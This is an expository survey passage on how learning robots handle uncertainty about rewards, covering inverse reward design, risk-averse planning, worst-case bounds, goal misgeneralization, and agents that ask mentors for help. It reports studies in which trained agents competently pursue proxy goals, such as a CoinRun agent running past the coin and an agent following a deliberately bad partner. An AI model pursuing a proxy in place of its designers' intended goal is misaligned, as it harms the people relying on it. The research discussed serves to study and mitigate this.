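The robot's behavior can easily depend on which distribution the designer chooses. In the earlier example with ice, a designer who thinks every penalty between 0 and 100 is equally likely plans with the average, 50. Another designer, unsure even of the order of magnitude, might assume a uniform distribution over the logarithm of the penalty between 1 and 100, and would plan with an average of 21.5. If avoiding the ice takes 30 extra steps, the first designer's robot goes around it and the second's crosses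 it, even though both robots have the same transcript.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Planning for the mean reward ignores how uncertain the learner is about the reward. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) observes that Bayesian learners often plan for either the mean or the single most probable reward, although a policy robust to the uncertainty would be preferable in fields such as healthcare.

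*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is an influential proposal for such a policy. Its learner starts from a reward that a person has written, not from demonstrations. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that optimizes her reward as written will drive through lava to reach the target.

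Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If w stands for the true weights and w̃ for the ones she writes, then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average total of each feature that a robot following w̃ would collect in the training environment, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over w. Since the training environment has no lava, the lava entry of φ̃ is zero whatever she writes, and the lava weight drops out of the formula. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for lava is the same as the prior.

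Computing the posterior exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward Alice could have written. One approximation is to work out the behaviour that the reward she wrote produces in training, pretend the robot has seen β demonstrations of it, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

If real demonstrations replace the pretended ones in this approximation, the posterior is still no narrower than the prior for features that were missing in training, and the planning step still works because it can use any posterior. The assumption about Alice, which tells the robot which environment she had in mind for her reward, doesn't carry over. A learner with demonstrations doesn't need it, because the transcript already records where the expert acted.

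The robot's route then depends on how it plans. If the prior for the lava weight is symmetric around zero, its mean is zero, so a robot that plans for the mean drives through the lava just as the literal robot does. The risk-averse robot samples possible weights from the posterior and picks the path with the best worst-case reward over those samples. It can find the worst case for the path as a whole or separately at each step. The stepwise version is more cautious and worked better in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect it worked better because each kind of terrain needs a bad weight in only one sample, whereas the whole-path version needs a single sample with bad weights for all of them.

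Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. In cell 7, suppose the sample contains two candidates, u = 10 and v = 0, or u = 0 and v = 10. Adding 100 to both rewards in one candidate does not change how an expert would act in that cell, but it can change what the robot does. Adding it to the second candidate makes the worst cases 10 for left and 0 for right, so the robot steps left. Adding it to the first makes the robot step right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure rewards relative to a baseline. Using the starting state as the baseline makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure. In their tests, the average features from training worked best as the baseline, perhaps because the robot could usually still find a path like those it had used in training.

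### Lavaland

The main experiments used a gridworld. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. The researchers counted the runs in which the robot entered lava. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, the risk-averse robot avoided lava much more reliably than the literal one.

In a harder version, no feature marked lava. The robot saw each cell as 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and Alice fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of target, dirt and grass. Many linear rewards matched on those three terrains but differed on lava, so the robot could still detect that a lava cell's value was uncertain. The results were much the same as with explicit features.

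All methods did worse when a classifier had already sorted each cell into one of the three known types. The classifier labelled some lava cells as targets, much as ice was mistaken for water in the earlier example. It seems better to let the robot reason about raw observations if a linear reward on them is plausible, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it often won't be. For example, if the robot saw only the amounts of red, green and blue in each cell, probably no weighted sum of these would come close to the true reward.

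In another test, two sensors gave matching readings on every training map, but at deployment one sensor's reading for lava resembled the target and the other's resembled grass. This is the earlier problem of features that always change together. The risk-averse robot went to a target that registered on both sensors.

### What caution costs

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would pass up a giant pot of gold, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be necessary. In the corridor with a door to the side room, a cautious robot walks left from cell 3 for a guaranteed 8. If u is 30, going through the door is worth 26, so the cautious robot loses 18 every time.

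Whether a robot should avoid unfamiliar ground depends on how likely the ground is to be harmful and how bad the harm would be, and training doesn't supply these numbers. Suppose a new kind of ground has a 95% chance of being harmless, and going around it takes 20 extra steps. If crossing harmful ground is as bad as taking 1,000 extra steps, the expected harm from crossing is equivalent to 50 steps, so the detour is better by 30. If it is only as bad as taking 200 extra steps, the expected harm falls to 10, and the detour is worse by 10. A cautious robot that meets something new every day will spend a lot of its time on detours.

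In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) apply caution to real demonstrations and let the designer trade off risk against expected reward. The designer can do this by having the robot plan with a weighted average of the expected penalty and the average penalty in the worst 5% of cases. For ice with a penalty uniform between 0 and 100, the two values are 50 and 97.5. If the way round takes 60 extra steps, the robot crosses only if the expected penalty gets more than 79% of the weight. The designer has to choose that weight, because the demonstrations don't determine it.

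Caution also requires a safe alternative. Lavaland usually had a dirt path, but a robot in cell 7 has only two options, both with unknown rewards. The best it can do is toss a coin, which guarantees an expected regret of at most 5, and only because the earlier example limited the rewards to 10.

### The worst case needs a bound

Without such a limit, every policy has an infinite worst-case regret, so the worst case doesn't help the robot choose. Suppose that either u = k and v = 0 or the reverse, and that k could be any positive number. All these rewards fit everything the expert does in the corridor. As in the earlier example with k = 10, no policy can guarantee an expected regret below k/2, which now has no upper limit.

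In their paper on centroids, Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can happen when a learner transfers an optimal expert's behaviour to a new environment, even though it knows the expert's policy exactly. One of the rewards in their proof makes all behaviour optimal in training, so the expert's actions can't rule it out. Amin and Singh had noted the simplest case, a constant reward, which is consistent with any expert behaviour.

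The usual remedy is to assume a bound. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) restricts rewards to values between 0 and 1, then chooses the output with the smallest worst-case error over the feasible set and reports that error. In the paper's example, a person attaches values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a road. The learner must estimate how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left. After six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, the difference could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The method reports the midpoint, 0.20, with a possible error of 0.82. The true value was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary feasible reward has a worst-case error of 1.64.

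The reported error is no more reliable than the assumed bound on rewards. In cell 7, the guaranteed regret is 5 if rewards lie between 0 and 10, and 50 if they lie between 0 and 100. The bound can also change what the robot does. If going around the ice takes 60 extra steps, a robot that plans for the worst case goes around when the largest possible penalty is 100 and crosses when it is 50. In the centroid paper, Lazzati and Metelli say that it isn't clear how choosing one bounded set of rewards over another biases the result, and that the resulting worst-case problem is generally computationally hard to solve.

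The risk-averse robot of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never faces an infinite penalty, because it considers only a finite sample of rewards, but the size of that sample in effect limits the penalty. If the prior for the lava weight is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 10, the worst of 100 samples is about −25 on average, and the worst of 10,000 is about −39. With a detour of 30 steps, the robot would typically drive through the lava if it used 100 samples and go round it if it used 10,000.

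Engineers can sometimes justify a bound on other grounds. If 500 steps of work would pay for a new robot, and the lava can at worst destroy the robot, then 500 is a sensible limit. That limit would be far too low if a person might be standing on the other side.

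## Finding the deciding situation in advance, or asking at deployment

A robot in cell 7 cannot work out what the expert wants there by making assumptions or being cautious. Its designer may still be able to find out. The designer can search before deployment for situations where the candidate goals require different actions and have the robot ask about those, or let the robot ask after deployment when it reaches one.

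### A goal that works only in training

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. The coin is always at the far right of the training levels, and an agent trained on them by reinforcement learning collects it reliably. If the coin is in the middle of a level instead, the agent jumps over it and continues to the right-hand wall.

This is an example of goal misgeneralization, which *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) defines as competently pursuing the wrong goal in situations unlike those in training. The agent follows a proxy, a goal that matched the true one throughout training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall" earned the same reward in every training level, so no amount of training on those levels could distinguish them. The two goals correspond to r and r′ in the two-reward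 argument.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had more information. It had to visit coloured targets in the right order, and during training a partner bot sometimes showed it the order. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the targets in the worst possible order, the agent followed that one too, although it could observe the penalty for each wrong target.

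Brown and Young trained 108 agents in mazes that each contained a single goal object, such as a red cross. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, a choice the agents had never faced in training. One score per object predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out test pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from a first stage of training survived a second stage with a different goal. An agent can therefore act consistently on a preference that nobody meant to teach it, without showing any sign of uncertainty.

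### Training where the goals come apart

If the deciding situations are possible but rare in training, a designer can make them more common. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". The paper calls each maze layout a level and distinguishes two kinds.

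- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Levels with the cheese in the corner are of this kind.
- In a C-distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return under the true goal by more than C.

The constant C specifies the size of the failure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that an early definition of goal misgeneralization required a low reward without specifying how low.

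Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return over the training levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and one training level in 1,000 is distinguishing. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.001 on average in training, which imperfect training can easily leave uncorrected. If every level is distinguishing after deployment, the same mouse can lose more than C on each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists when the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

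They propose minimizing the largest expected regret over all levels instead. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has a worst-case regret of zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum loses at most ε in any level, and therefore at most ε on average, whatever mix of levels it meets after deployment. The reward is known here, and the worst case is over levels rather than over rewards, which the cautious planners of the previous section guarded against.

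In practice, a second program, the adversary, selects levels where the agent's regret appears high. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these are the levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the mouse practices more on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three ways of choosing levels.

- Domain randomization draws levels from the training distribution as they come.
- Prioritized level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on those.
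- ACCEL also makes random edits to stored levels and keeps the results if their regret is high.

The experiments used three gridworlds. In two, training usually put the cheese in the corner or on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, but the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake wasted time on them. Distinguishing levels made up between one in 100,000 and one in ten of the training levels.

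Domain randomization needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing to generalise correctly in the corner and chest environments, and about 1% in the dish environment. In the corner environment, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. ACCEL was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, provided it could compute the highest achievable return exactly.

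Without that help, the programs used the best return the agent had ever obtained in a level as their estimate of the highest achievable return. This failed in the chest environment, where an agent seldom gets a high return in a distinguishing level by luck. The estimated regret for those levels was too low, so the adversary chose them too rarely, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization.

If the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, prioritized replay had none to store. ACCEL could still succeed, but only if its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. In the side room example, the corresponding edit would be to start a run in cell 7 or open a door to it.

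Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they assume that an agent can train in distinguishing levels once the adversary has found them. They also assume a reliable reward signal in those levels, which separates their problem from inverse reinforcement learning. Their mouse receives a reward when it reaches the cheese, wherever the cheese is. A learner that has only demonstrations can't calculate its true regret and has to estimate it from its candidate rewards, as Buening and his co-authors do in their environment-design method.

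A correct reward signal gives more information than a demonstration. A robot that steps left from cell 7 and receives a reward of 3 can determine u exactly, while an optimal expert's step left shows only that u is at least v. But somebody has to write a reward that is correct in the unusual level. Under Alice's written reward, driving through lava adds no regret, so an adversary looking for high regret would miss the lava levels that matter most.

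### Telling the person what is missing

Sometimes the person could have shown the robot what to do but didn't think of it. Someone who is teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't mind about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own level of attention. A person produces a trajectory τ with probability

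P(τ) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) ),

where φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the trajectory, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how reliably the demonstrations reflect that. If βᵢ is zero, θᵢ could be anything. Their method, ASQ, looks for such features and asks about them.

1. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the first demonstrations. People tend to keep a feature steady if they are attending to it.
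2. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators, some of whom optimise the feature and some of whom ignore it. It then picks the set of features that the person most probably neglected.
3. It names them in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop".
4. The person gives further demonstrations with those features in mind. For each batch of demonstrations, the learner gives more weight to the features that the person was presumably attending to.

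Merker and colleagues tested ASQ on a simulated arm with four features: distance to the laptop, distance to a person, height above the table and tilt of the cup. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five more on request. ASQ recovered the reward better than requests about random features when the teacher had ignored one feature. It also did better when the teacher had ignored two, by an amount that depended on which two. ASQ still worked with four irrelevant objects, because a language model had first removed them from the list.

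Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. Before giving corrective demonstrations, they received no guidance, watched the robot carry out what it had learned, or were told which feature it was uncertain about. On a scale where the range of possible rewards is 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when people were told the feature, but got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when they watched the robot. People who watched the robot often misjudged what it had failed to learn.

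The gain depended heavily on step 4. When Merker and colleagues weighted all demonstrations equally, the explanation condition also got worse, by 0.017. When they used the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the learner knowing what the person was attending to. The study doesn't show how well the robot detects neglected features with real people, because the explanation always named the right feature.

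Merker and colleagues also mention features that stay constant because of how the training was set up, but their test is poorly suited to finding them. If no laptop stood near the arm's path, or no training room had a wet floor, the feature hardly varies, and the method treats low variation as a sign of careful attention. Suppose the variance over ten demonstrations averages 1 for an attended feature and 4 for a neglected one, and both follow the chi-squared shape the method assumes. As the observed variance approaches zero, the evidence for attention approaches 512 to 1.

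A designer could fix part of this by having the robot report every feature that never changed, but this works only for features on the robot's list, which the method takes as given. A demonstration can answer the question only if somebody brings a laptop or wets the floor. Otherwise the person has to explain in words what to do.

### Asking after deployment

If a robot can still ask questions after deployment, nobody needs to foresee cell 7, because the robot can ask when it gets there and the expert can answer. The proof still holds, since it covers only the transcript before that question. Asking at deployment breaks the access condition, so a previously unseen state becomes a training state.

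In the ten-state example, the learner has answers for six states and meets one of the ten at random in each run. If it recognises when it has no answer for a state and asks there, it needs only four more questions and makes no mistakes. It meets all four missing states after about 21 runs, on average. A learner that asks in a random tenth of its runs takes about 208 runs to get the same four answers and makes about 18 mistakes on the way.

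Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) that agents like the one in CoinRun have difficulty recognising when to ask for help. They trained an agent with the coin at the far right, then tested it with the coin elsewhere and let it ask a mentor, a second program trained on the test levels, for the right action. They tried five methods that prompted the agent to ask whenever it was unsure which action to take. All five improved its performance, and none was clearly better than the others.

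But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues therefore tried a detector that flagged unusual observations. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the screen than on the raw image, but it only matched an agent that asked at random moments. Random asking also clearly beat all five methods based on the agent's uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspect that it did well because some of the questions came early in the level, before the agent had gone wrong.

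They then trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask, though a designer could not normally train on those levels. The program given the raw image asked in 11.4% of time steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The program given only the agent's internal representation asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent probably didn't represent the coin at all, since running right had always been enough. Such an agent couldn't detect a misplaced coin, just as the robot whose software labels ice as water couldn't detect the ice.

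*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, suggests that the difficulty is not limited to CoinRun. It compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control in 19 environments. The agent never practised with an expert before the test, so the researchers simulated the handover beforehand, using a half-trained copy of the agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a program trained under test conditions.

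### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An agent that asks too late can sometimes undo its mistake, but not if it has entered a trap, a state from which it can never recover. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. Action a yields a reward of 1 and leaves the state unchanged, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another possible environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that has to learn by trying does badly in at least one of these environments, so it needs advice from someone who already knows which action is safe.

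The agent also can't just ask for help less and less often. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure success by the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. A policy with a 99.9% chance of being safe in each round has only a 37% chance of being safe for all of 1,000 rounds. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would.

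They avoid this by assuming more about the mentor. An action the mentor recommended in one situation must be nearly as good in similar ones, with a loss of at most L times the distance between them. The mentor's policy must also belong to a class that is simple enough to learn. The agent can then ask the mentor when nothing in its experience is close enough to its current situation, and over time both its rate of asking and its added risk of catastrophe go to zero. The distance rule violates the no-link condition, so it carries the usual risk that two situations look alike but require different actions.

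*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Its bound on total regret after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions in which situations can differ. Ignoring constants, the bound on average regret per step falls to 0.1 after 10,000 steps if n is 1, but only after 10²² steps if n is 10. The theorem shows that an agent can learn safely and become self-sufficient, but it gives no useful estimate of how long a robot with a camera would need.

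### Delegative inverse reinforcement learning

In these results the agent either knows the reward function or tries to do as well as its mentor. Kosoy's essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a version in which the agent must also learn what the advisor wants. Only the advisor knows the environment and the reward. In each round the agent either acts or delegates, in which case the advisor acts and the agent observes the choice. The agent has a prior over a list of hypotheses about the environment, the reward and the advisor. It delegates when every action it could take has too high an expected loss under its current beliefs.

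In the discussion below the essay, Kosoy describes an environment with three actions. One is a trap, one gives no reward, and one gives a reward of 1 each time. The agent doesn't know which is which. It starts by delegating, observes which action the advisor chooses most often, and takes that action from then on. An agent that always delegated would get only about half the possible reward, because the advisor often picks the harmless zero-reward action.

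The theorem guarantees that as the planning horizon t grows, the agent earns almost all the reward that anyone could. The proof uses a policy that delegates in a number of rounds of order t^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 100 rounds out of 1,000, or 10,000 out of a million. This guarantee is far stronger than any possible for a learner confined to the corridor, and it depends on three assumptions.

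The agent's list of hypotheses must include the true one. If the designer left out ice, the agent may be sure that an unsafe step is safe, and then it won't delegate.

The advisor must hardly ever step into a trap. In the three-action example, the probability of doing so must shrink faster than exp(−t^(2/3)). Taken literally for a horizon of 1,000 rounds, that is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which no person could achieve. Kosoy calls the assumption unrealistically strong. The 2019 paper requires an advisor who never enters a trap but who needs only a small chance of taking the best action. But it assumes that the agent knows the reward function from the start and considers only finitely many hypotheses.

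The advice must also remain genuine. Kosoy allows "corrupt" states, where somebody has tampered with the channel or manipulated the advisor, but the agent must be able to stay out of them for a long time without giving up much reward. The advisor must also avoid these states as if the agent would do its worst once it entered one. An agent that trusted its advisor in a corrupt state would resemble the agent that followed the bad partner from target to target.

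An advisor who knows everything about the environment is unrealistic too, and Kosoy extends the theorem to advisors who have only beliefs about it. The agent then does about as well as anyone could with those beliefs. If the expert has never been in the side room and doesn't know what either step leads to, the robot gets the expert's best guess when it asks in cell 7.

### An expert who answers in time

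Even a well-informed expert has to be free to answer. If each question takes a minute, one person can serve 60 cars that each ask once an hour, as long as the questions are evenly spaced. But unfamiliar situations often affect many machines at the same time. If all 60 cars ask at the first snowfall, the last one waits an hour for its answer.

The robot also needs something safe to do while it waits. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second, can recognise an unfamiliar obstacle 150 metres ahead, and needs 8 seconds to get an answer. It covers 240 metres in that time, so it reaches the obstacle before the answer arrives. At 15 metres per second it covers only 120 metres, so the answer arrives in time. The car would have to drive at the lower speed wherever such an obstacle might appear, or be able to stop safely as soon as it sees one.
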